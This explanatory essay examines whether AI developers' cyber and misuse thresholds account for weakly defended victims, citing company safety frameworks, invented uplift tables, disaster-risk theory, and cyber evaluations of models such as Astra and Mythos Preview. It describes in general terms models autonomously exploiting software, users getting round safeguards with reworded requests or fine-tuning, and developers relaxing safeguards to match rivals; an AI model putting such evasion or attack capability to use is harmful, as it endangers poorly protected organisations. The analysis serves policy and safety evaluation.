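# Do AI safety thresholds account for weakly defended people, organisations and states?

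## What a safety threshold assumes about the victim

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards or hold back a release. Many of these thresholds concern misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Developers set them out in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the developer reduced it (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

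The people and organisations exposed to AI misuse differ greatly in what they can withstand. A bank with its own security team can keep operating through an attack that would close a village clinic for a month. Whether a threshold accounts for that difference depends on what the people who set it assumed about the victim, and they seldom write this down.

### How a threshold works

A developer could in principle set its limit in terms of risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can yet estimate the equivalent figure for an AI model with any confidence, but testers can measure what the model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies rely mainly on capability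 thresholds for now, though they call capability an "imperfect proxy" for risk. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes the usual rule as "if-then" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The developer first checks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without extra protection. If it does, the developer must judge whether the safeguards it can add are good enough for release or for further training. The Forum notes that this judgement also considers "societal resilience", which is one place where the rule could take account of the victim's condition.

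The company that develops a model usually sets the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the chief executive and a designated officer the final call on whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. The company does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. An internal group of safety leaders reviews those safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to the company's leadership. Lawmakers have added some limits too. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a measure of computing effort rather than ability.

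A recent case shows what a developer may do when a model might have crossed a safety threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described further steps, prompted partly by a separate security incident. The company had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. It estimated that the new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A model that stays below the threshold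 triggers none of these measures, so it matters a good deal where the threshold falls and what the developer measures it against.

### Attacker, help, victim, harm

Any threshold for misuse rests on assumptions about who the attacker is, how much the model helps, who the victim is, and how large the harm must be. The model's help is usually called uplift, meaning the ability it gives a person beyond what they could do without it. To measure uplift, an evaluator has to fix a threat baseline, the assumptions about the attacker, the victim and the tools available without the model. The part describing the victim's protection or resilience can be called the target baseline.

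Developers specify some of these assumptions in more detail than others. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, describes the attacker, the help and the harm, but not the victim. The attacker is a well-resourced team, and a footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The model must do work for which the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists if the best AI models available were those of 2023. The harm must be at least as bad as COVID-19. Leaving out the victim is partly defensible because a pandemic threatens everybody, but the quality of the hospitals people can use varies widely.

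Cybersecurity thresholds have a similar gap. Jackson, Raman and colleagues found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) that company thresholds often leave it unclear whether they refer to a model's raw ability or its ability in a particular setting. Their example concerns the attacker, who might be a novice or an expert, but the same question arises about the victim.

An invented example shows how much the choice of victim can matter. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model raises a novice's success rate at breaking into a medical network by 30 percentage points or more. Testers give novices twenty attempts without the model and twenty with it. They repeat the test on different networks but keep everything else the same, including the patient records the novices try to obtain.

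| Victim | Break-ins without the model | Break-ins with the model | Uplift | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital that patches and monitors its network | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 5 points | No |
| Clinic with old software and nobody watching | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 50 points | Yes |
| Clinic that never changed its default password | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 10 points | No |

The hospital is a hardened target, meaning that its system is patched, monitored and configured to good security practice. Both clinics are weakly defended targets, with gaps in basic security and little or no monitoring. If the developer tests only against the hospital, it concludes that the model needs no new safeguards, but if it tests against the first clinic, it concludes that the same model, used by the same novices, does need them.

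However, the second clinic, in the last row, is the worst defended of the three, yet the model adds little to the danger it faces because the novices hardly needed help. So a weaker victim does not always make a stronger case against a model. In this example, the model adds the most danger for victims in the middle, whose modest defences used to stop unskilled attackers.

Attackers' success rate without the model can also change. Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that from tools already available. Suppose another company now releases an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), and novices using it break into the first clinic 13 times out of 20. The original model's uplift drops from 50 points to 5, so that model no longer crosses the threshold, although the clinic is in more danger than before. The Frontier Model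 Forum uses the term "risk creep" for the general problem that many small increases in risk, none of which crosses a threshold, can add up to a large one. Raman and colleagues call it a slippery slope to justify open-weight releases with such comparisons. A fixed comparison date, such as Anthropic's 2023, avoids this drift but doesn't settle which victim the evaluator should have in mind.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

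Researchers who study floods and earthquakes met this problem long before anyone tested an AI model. They separate the dangerous event from the condition of the people it strikes. In the version used by UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), a United Nations publication, disaster risk is a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the harmful event or process, such as a storm of a given strength. Exposure, as PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines it, is the situation of people, buildings and other assets in the places that the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is how much harm a person, organisation or state suffers from a given event, because of limited means to prevent it, absorb it or recover. (The UN's current definition, in UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), lists people's capacity to cope as a fourth factor.)

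People often write disaster risk as a product of several factors. In *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues give a two-factor version, R = H × V, where R is risk, H is hazard and V is vulnerability. They call it a "pseudo-equation" because nobody thinks the quantities literally multiply. The multiplication sign means that if any factor is zero, there is no disaster. A violent storm over an empty sea harms nobody, and in theory neither does one over a town with no vulnerability.

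Their best example is a landslide. Heavy rain can wash away houses in the wealthy canyons above Los Angeles and in the hillside slums of Rio de Janeiro. But the rich chose to live on the slope, can pay for engineering that makes slides rarer, and have insurance, savings and credit to help them recover. A poor family may lose its home, clothes and tools in a single slide, which leaves it less able to withstand the next one.

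The same holds for whole economies. Disasters in 2023 caused $69.57 billion in direct losses in North America, about 0.23% of its GDP, according to UNDRR (2025). Micronesia's losses that year came to 46% of its GDP, and UNDRR notes that insurance and other ways of sharing such losses were much less common there. Micronesia lost far less in dollars, so an AI threshold that counts harm in dollars would rank its loss as the less severe. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025), and neither region's loss would reach that dollar amount.

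In terms of this scheme, a capability test measures only part of the hazard, because it shows what an attacker could do with the model but not how many attackers will try. It does not measure exposure. It accounts for vulnerability only if it includes a victim, such as a simulated network, and then only at the level of vulnerability the testers chose. Each row of the table in the invented example represents one such level.

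The comparison with natural disasters is limited because attackers, unlike natural hazards, choose their victims. They may prefer a weak victim because it is easier to attack, or a strong one because it has more to steal. Vulnerability can therefore affect how often attacks happen as well as how much harm they do, which is, if anything, another reason to consider the victim.

Safety limits in other industries sometimes depend on who could be harmed. Koessler and colleagues note that oil and gas facilities in the United States must meet stricter thresholds for risks to schools, hospitals or prisons.

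### Whose defences count

A developer's own defences can enter a threshold in two quite different ways, which are easy to run together.

A developer may count its own safeguards as the protection that matters. OpenAI assesses the likelihood of severe harm with threat models that "take our safeguards into account", and Anthropic analyses the risk that remains "after accounting for our mitigations". OpenAI also relied on its own safeguards when it responded to Astra by isolating the model, restricting its access to networks and monitoring what it did. A good argument for this approach is that if a model refuses to help an attacker, or the developer catches the attempt, the clinic is as safe as the bank without either having to do anything.

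The weakness is that this protection depends on the safeguards working. Raman and colleagues argued in early 2025 that some thresholds should be set as if there were no safeguards, because users could get round virtually all of them with cleverly worded requests or remove them by training the model further. Safeguards have improved since, and Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong case that theirs are hard to evade. But when safeguards fail, the bank still has its security team, whereas the clinic was relying on the developer to prevent the attack.

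A developer may instead imagine that its victims are about as well protected as itself. A company with excellent security engineers might easily come to think of a patched and monitored network as normal. No framework states this assumption, so anyone who suspects it has to infer it from the wording of thresholds, from the networks and people that evaluators choose for their tests, and from what happens to weaker parties once a model is in use.

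Each of these clues has more than one possible explanation, and the wording alone doesn't show which is right. For example, several companies refer to hardened targets in their cyber thresholds. They may have believed that most victims are hardened. They could equally have been marking how strong a model must be to cause a catastrophe, reasoning that a model able to defeat good defences will defeat poor ones too. Or they may have thought that weak targets already fall to existing tools, as the clinic with the default password does.

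### A weak claim and a strong one

The complaint that thresholds overlook weakly defended people, organisations and states has a weaker and a stronger version, and the evidence for the weaker version is not enough to support the stronger one.

The weak form of the claim is that thresholds do not measure harm to weaker parties. Evidence for it would include thresholds that leave out the victim or describe only a strong one, tests that use a single well-defended network or a typical user, and definitions of harm that exclude the ruin of a clinic or the bankruptcy of an island. A threshold that recorded the victim's condition, or a test repeated on weaker targets, would count against it. Official disaster statistics have a similar gap. They often omit small disasters, although PreventionWeb reports an estimate that small, recurrent events account for 42% or more of economic losses from disasters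 in low- and middle-income countries.

In its strong form, the claim is that thresholds therefore permit harm that they should prevent. That claim needs much more evidence. Someone would have to find weaker parties harmed in an attack that used a model its developer had placed below the relevant threshold, and show that the attacker would probably have failed without the model. They would also have to show that the safeguards reserved for models above the threshold would probably have stopped the attack. And the harm must be of a kind that thresholds ought to cover. Anthropic, for example, limits its policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other concerns through its rules for users and its research on social impacts. If those other measures protect the clinic well enough, the strong claim can be false even if the weak one is true.

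Thresholds set for catastrophes arguably do little damage even if they overlook smaller harms. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an otherwise critical commentary, suggests that small-scale misuse will probably happen, and be noticed, before large-scale misuse does. A company that runs a model on its own servers can then withdraw it. This is reassuring about catastrophes, but less so for the first small victims, whose losses alert the company. Their losses may also go unnoticed. Wisner and colleagues observe that many extreme events that take only a few lives and damage only a local economy go completely unreported, and a clinic with nobody watching its network may not be able to tell that it was attacked, let alone that the attacker had help from an AI model.

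## Company cyber thresholds and the hardened target

The wording of developers' published cyber thresholds may show what they assume about the victim. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum set out the thresholds of six members as they stood in January: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that several treat the ability to attack well-protected systems as an important marker, using words such as "patched", "hardened" and "state of the art", but that there is little agreement on what counts as good protection.

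Some of the wording in these companies' thresholds suggests that they set their limits by what a model could do to well-defended targets, such as banks, and overlooked weakly defended ones, such as clinics. Other wording contradicts this.

### What the companies wrote

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break in.

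The table below shows what each threshold assumes. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying it in September 2026. The Google row uses the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April. The Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rows give the January 2026 wording. Anthropic has since dropped the threshold shown in its row. The Forum included only thresholds on which its members broadly agree, so a company may have others.

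| Threshold | Victim's defences | Attacker's skill | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Reasonably hardened" on one route, unstated on the other | Unstated | "Existing bottlenecks" to larger-scale attacks |
| OpenAI, Critical | "Hardened" on both routes | Little or none, because the model works alone | Unstated |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Company network that follows best practice, for example fully patched | Unstated, because the attack is automated | Unstated |
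| Meta, Cyber 2 | Popular software that follows best practice | Unstated, because the attack is automated | How fast defenders find and patch flaws |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Unstated; the victims are "individuals or corporations" | Unstated | Unstated |
| Microsoft, High | Unstated; critical infrastructure is an example | Low to medium | Unstated |
| Microsoft, Critical | "Hardened" on one route, unstated on the other | Expert on the hardened route, low on the other | Unstated |
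| Amazon | Unstated | Moderate | Publicly available research and tools |
| Google | Unstated | Unstated | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, before version 3.0 | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

Only OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft mention a well-protected victim, and each also has a threshold, or a way to reach one, that doesn't mention such a victim. OpenAI is the only company whose top level requires a model to defeat a hardened target.

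The companies say more about the attacker than about the victim. Amazon, for instance, assumes an attacker with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out the most skilled and best-funded groups, even though those groups may be able to do the most harm. A novice with modest help from a model would be more likely to attack a clinic than a bank, so a threshold about novices may well cover weakly defended victims implicitly.

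The Forum's own advice has the same imbalance. The Forum tells companies to write down their key assumptions, such as the tools, skills and resources an attack requires and the ability of different attackers, but its examples don't include the strength of the victim's defences. At another point in the process, it does suggest identifying particular targets.

### Clauses that reach weaker victims

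OpenAI's High level applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One way to do this is to automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". The other is to automate the work of finding and using software flaws that are "operationally relevant". In that case, OpenAI does not specify how well protected the victim must be, so a flaw in an old program that half the clinics in a country still run would seem to qualify. The danger that OpenAI associates with the High level is that automation could greatly increase the volume of the kinds of attack that already happen.

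Nobody outside the company can tell exactly what this clause covers. AI Lab Watch called the High threshold "pretty vague" and objected to the word "automating", since models might make human attackers far more effective before they could automate the work. Weakly defended victims would feel the effects as soon as anyone else.

Meta's third threshold covers "widespread economic damage" through large-scale fraud and scams, and Meta explicitly includes individuals among the victims. People can lose their savings to a scam however well their computers are patched. This threshold is probably the clearest counterexample to the idea that company thresholds cover only attacks on well-defended targets.

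Microsoft has four levels of cyber risk. At Medium, a model helps a low-skilled person with phishing and similar tricks by automating parts of the work, such as picking targets. At High, it gives meaningful help to someone of low to medium skill in carrying out highly disruptive or destructive attacks. Hardened targets appear only at Critical, and a model can also reach that level by helping a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies with several levels take some measures well before risk becomes intolerable. How much Microsoft's lower levels protect a weakly defended clinic depends on what the company does when a model reaches them.

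Google's threshold depends on the harm and doesn't mention the victim's defences. A model reaches it by providing enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success, so ten thousand break-ins at small organisations could in principle count as much as one disaster at a large one. The threshold doesn't specify whether Google would add them up that way.

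Google's framework has a second, lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". It has no such level for cyberattacks, so a model that made significant but not severe cyberattacks easier would not cross any cyber threshold in the framework, whoever the victims were. Google says it may add lower levels for other risks as its understanding of the threats develops, and that its other safety practices deal with risks outside the framework.

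### The assumption behind zero-days

So the words "hardened target" are weaker evidence than they first appear. But a threshold can also assume a strong victim without mentioning one.

The Forum found that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker. An attacker needs an unknown flaw mainly when the victim has fixed the known ones, and known flaws are enough to attack a clinic that hasn't installed a patch for three years. Amazon's threshold requires a model to help discover "new" flaws, so a model that could exploit only old ones would not meet it, even if it did so very cheaply on thousands of neglected networks. Such a model would probably fall short of Meta's first two thresholds as well. It might reach OpenAI's High level, by removing a bottleneck to larger-scale attacks, or Google's level, if the total harm were great enough.

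Anthropic's old threshold contained a similar hint. It applied to models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. One of its examples was extensive "hard-to-detect" intrusions, a phrase that makes most sense if the victim is trying to detect intrusions.

Anthropic dropped this threshold as part of a much larger rewrite of its policy, version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the Forum's report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone involved, acknowledged that the new version moved away from "hard commitments". Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently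 in version 3.4, effective on 8 July. Anthropic says that version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, among other changes. There is no confirmation that any of the four revisions restored a cyber threshold.

### Marginal risk and whose defences it counts

Whether a model crosses a threshold, and how much protection it then needs, can depend on marginal risk. The comparison goes roughly as follows.

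1. The developer chooses a kind of attack and a kind of attacker, such as novices trying to steal patient records.
2. It estimates how often those attackers would succeed with the tools they already have.
3. It takes existing defences into account, because they determine how many of the attempts fail. These include the victims' own patches and monitoring, and also the safeguards on other companies' models.
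4. It estimates how often the same attackers would succeed if they had the new model, with the new model's safeguards switched on.
5. It works out the difference, allows for any help the model gives to defenders, and decides whether the added risk is acceptable.

Existing defences can be hard to define because some potential victims are better protected than others. Suppose a software maker issues a patch for a serious flaw. A bank installs it that week, but a clinic installs it a year later, when a volunteer checks the server. If an AI developer counts the patch as an existing defence from the day of its release, it will conclude that a model able to exploit the flaw adds little risk. That conclusion is roughly right for the bank but wrong for the clinic during the year its server remains unpatched.

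Google's published list of considerations includes the effectiveness of its own safeguards, how widely it will release the model, the history of misuse, and the abilities and safeguards of other public models. The defences on that list are those of AI developers, not of society. Google mentions society's defences elsewhere, when it recommends against very strict security for protecting a cyber-capable model from theft. One reason it gives is that "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" could reduce the damage from a stolen model. This may be true for society on average, but a small organisation with no security staff is likely to be among the last to get automated defence, and attackers could use a stolen model against it in the meantime.

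The Forum likewise wants companies to weigh their models' benefits to defenders. A model that finds flaws helps software makers fix them, but here again, the fix protects users such as clinics only if they install it.

### How the baseline can drift

Comparison with the latest rival models can produce the "risk creep" mentioned earlier even if every developer follows its rule honestly.

Suppose novices break into a type of network 20% of the time without AI, and a developer must act if its model raises the rate by 10 percentage points or more over the best available tool. The first model raises the rate to 28%. Four more models from various companies then raise it to 36%, 44%, 52% and 60%. Each adds 8 points to the one before, so none crosses the threshold, although novices now succeed three times as often as they did without AI. If the developers had compared their models with the original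 20%, the second model would have crossed the threshold, with an increase of 16 points.

Google and OpenAI partly avoid this by using a fixed baseline, but only at one stage. Google judges whether a model has reached its cyber threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI. When Google then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider whether other public models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations". If they are, releasing its own model adds little risk. The second model in this example would therefore cross a threshold like Google's, but weak safeguards on rival models could still make its release easier to justify.

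OpenAI fixes its baseline even earlier, when it decides which areas of risk to track. It tracks an area only if the outcome was impossible to achieve with the tools of about 2021 "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". The test is fairly generous, because an old kind of attack can count as new if AI makes it much cheaper. Later, when OpenAI's safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own.

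The developers can reasonably reply that if attackers can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict safeguards on a second model will inconvenience honest users and stop hardly any attacks. Google says that some protections lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. To relax its safeguards on these grounds, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other model exists and poses the risk, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to show this.

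Those conditions would prevent the worst kind of race, in which each company sets its standards a little below the last company's, because a company that follows them can never become the least careful. But every company that follows them can still lower its standards to just above those of the least careful company with a model of similar ability. The condition about overall risk doesn't entirely prevent this, because a company could meet it each time while the total risk grew.

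The reply also depends on attackers being able to switch freely between models. If the unprotected rival costs more, is harder to use, or might be withdrawn, safeguards on the second model can still prevent some attacks. The reply is stronger when the rival is an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because its developer can't withdraw it.

Even when the reply is correct, models that other companies have already released may put the clinic in severe danger. Someone has to track the total risk, and a developer comparing its model with its rivals' models has little reason to. The Frontier Model Forum says there is still no settled answer to the related question of how to treat help that benefits each attacker only modestly but reaches so many novices that together they overwhelm defenders.

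### Why a threshold might name a strong victim

There is a good case for the hardened-target wording, first because these frameworks exist to prevent severe harm. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety measures address many lesser harms. In 2025 it removed persuasion risks from its framework because they did not fit its definition of severe harm, and it now handles them through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

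A narrow scope makes strict rules easier to accept. At the Critical level, OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. No developer would agree to halt development over every model that could help someone guess a default password. If almost every model crossed the threshold, it would soon become a formality, and the developer would probably weaken the safeguards attached to it.

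Tests against strong defences also reveal more about what a model can do. Plenty of existing tools can break into a neglected network, so a model that does so may not have shown anything new. A model that breaks into a well-built, fully patched system has probably done something that previously required a skilled team. OpenAI reserves Critical for abilities that create "a qualitatively new threat vector", and it regards attacks using novel zero-days as generally the most serious because they are scarce and hard to predict. Easy tests also become less informative as models improve. By the time OpenAI assessed Astra, it had retired two sets of tests it used for the High level because models were scoring too well on them.

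Finally, a model that can defeat a hardened system can presumably defeat a weak one, so on this view, a developer that considers the risk to a well-defended bank has also considered the risk to a poorly defended clinic.

That last argument has a problem with timing, because a model may become able to break into clinics long before it can break into banks, and a threshold based only on banks would not apply in between. OpenAI addresses this with a lower threshold, High. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and first rated one Critical in September, so for about seven months High safeguards applied to at least some of its models but Critical ones did not. If those safeguards worked against ordinary attacks, weakly defended organisations benefited from them. However, OpenAI designed them to reduce the risk of severe harm, and a safeguard can do that while still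 letting through some of the help an attacker would need against a single clinic.

The argument that frameworks should deal only with severe harm is also separate from the argument about hardened targets, although people often make them together. One can accept the first and still think that a developer should examine harm to weakly defended victims, because many small losses can add up to severe harm. The Forum suggests that companies study historical catastrophes, including the Morris Worm and NotPetya. Both programs spread themselves to any machine they could find a way into, and neither needed every victim to be well defended. A framework limited to severe harm therefore has good reason to leave out an attack that ruins one clinic, harsh as that is, but it should still cover an attack that ruins ten thousand of them.

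### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

A model reached OpenAI's current Critical threshold less than 18 months after OpenAI published it in April 2025. When it was published, AI Lab Watch thought the threshold sounded "extremely high".

OpenAI's first warning about Astra, in August 2026, was based on only a few days of test results. After further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model met the threshold. It was the first OpenAI model placed at that level, as earlier ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at the company, told reporters that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later OpenAI released the model, now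 called GPT-6 Astra, having concluded that its safeguards were sufficient.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find zero-days of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI's plain-language explanation of the rating closely follows the first criterion.

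Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measured how far it could get towards taking control. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning-effort setting. OpenAI warned that the score probably overstates the model's ability, because some of the flaws may have been in its training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory.

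OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days that OpenAI had not planted. This result is better evidence than the perfect score because the model could not have memorised the answers.

The most direct evidence came from long experiments on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel (the core program that controls the machine), along with standard research tools, web access and up to 64 AI agents working under it. The experts set the goal and supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to offer any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found a working way to take control through the browser. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked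 some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. The operating system was configured for strong security, and Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

The browser episode shows how easily even experts can misjudge whether a target is "hardened". OpenAI's experts began with one that was less protected than they thought, and the result would have been much less convincing if they had stopped there.

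Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for cyber risks, got results that are harder to interpret. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on what it considered fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts and Irregular may have used different systems or given the model different amounts of time and computing power. They may also have meant different things by "hardened", a problem the Frontier Model Forum pointed out in February.

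On the published evidence, the rating is reasonable but required some judgement. The threshold calls for "many" hardened critical systems, but the long experiments that OpenAI describes cover only one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results cover a wider range of targets, but none with the highest level of protection. OpenAI's framework allows for such judgement because the company considers all the available evidence rather than a single score. A cautious developer would also rather apply the rating too early than too late.

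These hardened targets were all software, not organisations with people watching their networks. That makes the evidence more relevant to weakly defended victims than the word "hardened" suggests. A clinic and a bank may run the same browser, and a zero-day in it exposes them both, but the bank may notice the intruder and will probably install the fix sooner. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software makers and withheld the product names, partly to protect systems that might remain unpatched.

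OpenAI made this decision under a framework it already meant to replace. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, after the first Astra results and a breach at another AI company, it said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it rated Astra using the old conditions, unchanged. It has since described its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, but there is no sign yet of a revised Preparedness Framework.

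The old wording also shapes what OpenAI expects of Astra's safeguards. OpenAI says the safeguards must prevent people from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in "hardened critical systems" or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. The catastrophes it planned for were a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a major intrusion into the international financial system. It considered both small groups of attackers and well-funded ones.

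In practice, many of the safeguards will also protect weaker victims, because a model that refuses to write an exploit does so whoever the target is. In OpenAI's tests with requests designed to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker trying to get into a clinic's old server may only need help with a flaw that has been public for years, and defenders routinely ask for help with the same flaws. Preventing such misuse without obstructing defenders is a different problem from the one OpenAI's Critical threshold describes.

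## The UK AI Security Institute's tests on undefended networks

The evidence behind OpenAI's Critical rating came from hardened software. Some of the clearest evidence on weakly defended networks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked AI models' cyber abilities since 2023. Many of AISI's tests are short puzzles that need only one or two skills. A real intrusion usually takes dozens of steps across several machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack without harming anyone.

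### A company network with nobody watching

AISI's best-documented range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network of about 20 machines in four connected sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The model must complete a chain of 32 steps to extract sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses results from the range, groups the steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. The testers give the model a goal and standard security tools, and it then works alone, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last.

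The range is easier to attack than many real networks. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to trick an employee or get past the outer defences. The designers planted weaknesses for it to find. No defenders respond to what it does, no protective software blocks it, and it isn't penalised for actions that would set off alarms in a well-run company.

Each run has a token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write while it works. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) AISI's usual limit on this range is 100 million tokens. Models get further when they have more tokens. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at 100 million tokens might therefore succeed for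 an attacker who pays for more.

### Three runs in ten, then six

No model finished the whole chain until April 2026, when AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that month but withheld from the public. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the chain in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

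In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier version had never finished Cooling Tower, although it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, not the industrial part.

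The table combines figures from AISI with those that Anterola and colleagues collected. The budget was 100 million tokens except for GPT-4o.

| Model | Runs | Average steps, out of 32 | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10, at 10 million tokens | 1.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10 for each version | 22 (first version) | 3 (first version), 6 (newer version) |

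The figure of 2 for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's report on the model, while AISI reported 3 of 10 in May. With so few runs, a difference of one means very little.

In July, open-weight models were some way behind the best closed models. The best open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, got about as far over ten runs as Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, did worse. But a run that used the full 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

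### How a bank and a clinic would read the result

In April AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, once someone had gained access to the network. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The security chief of a large bank could be fairly calm about these results. The bank has staff watching its network day and night and software that blocks suspicious activity, and AISI had not tested the model against either. Nothing in the test discouraged the model from setting off alarms, whereas at the bank a single alarm at step four might have ended the attack. Even without these defences, the first version failed in seven runs out of ten.

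The result means something different for a clinic whose IT support is a volunteer who comes in on Thursdays. AISI describes the lack of defenders and alarms as differences between its range and real networks, which is true of the bank's network. But nobody is watching the clinic's network either, and nobody would hear an alarm there. The missing defences therefore make the test more realistic for the clinic, even though they leave the bank unsure what the result means for it.

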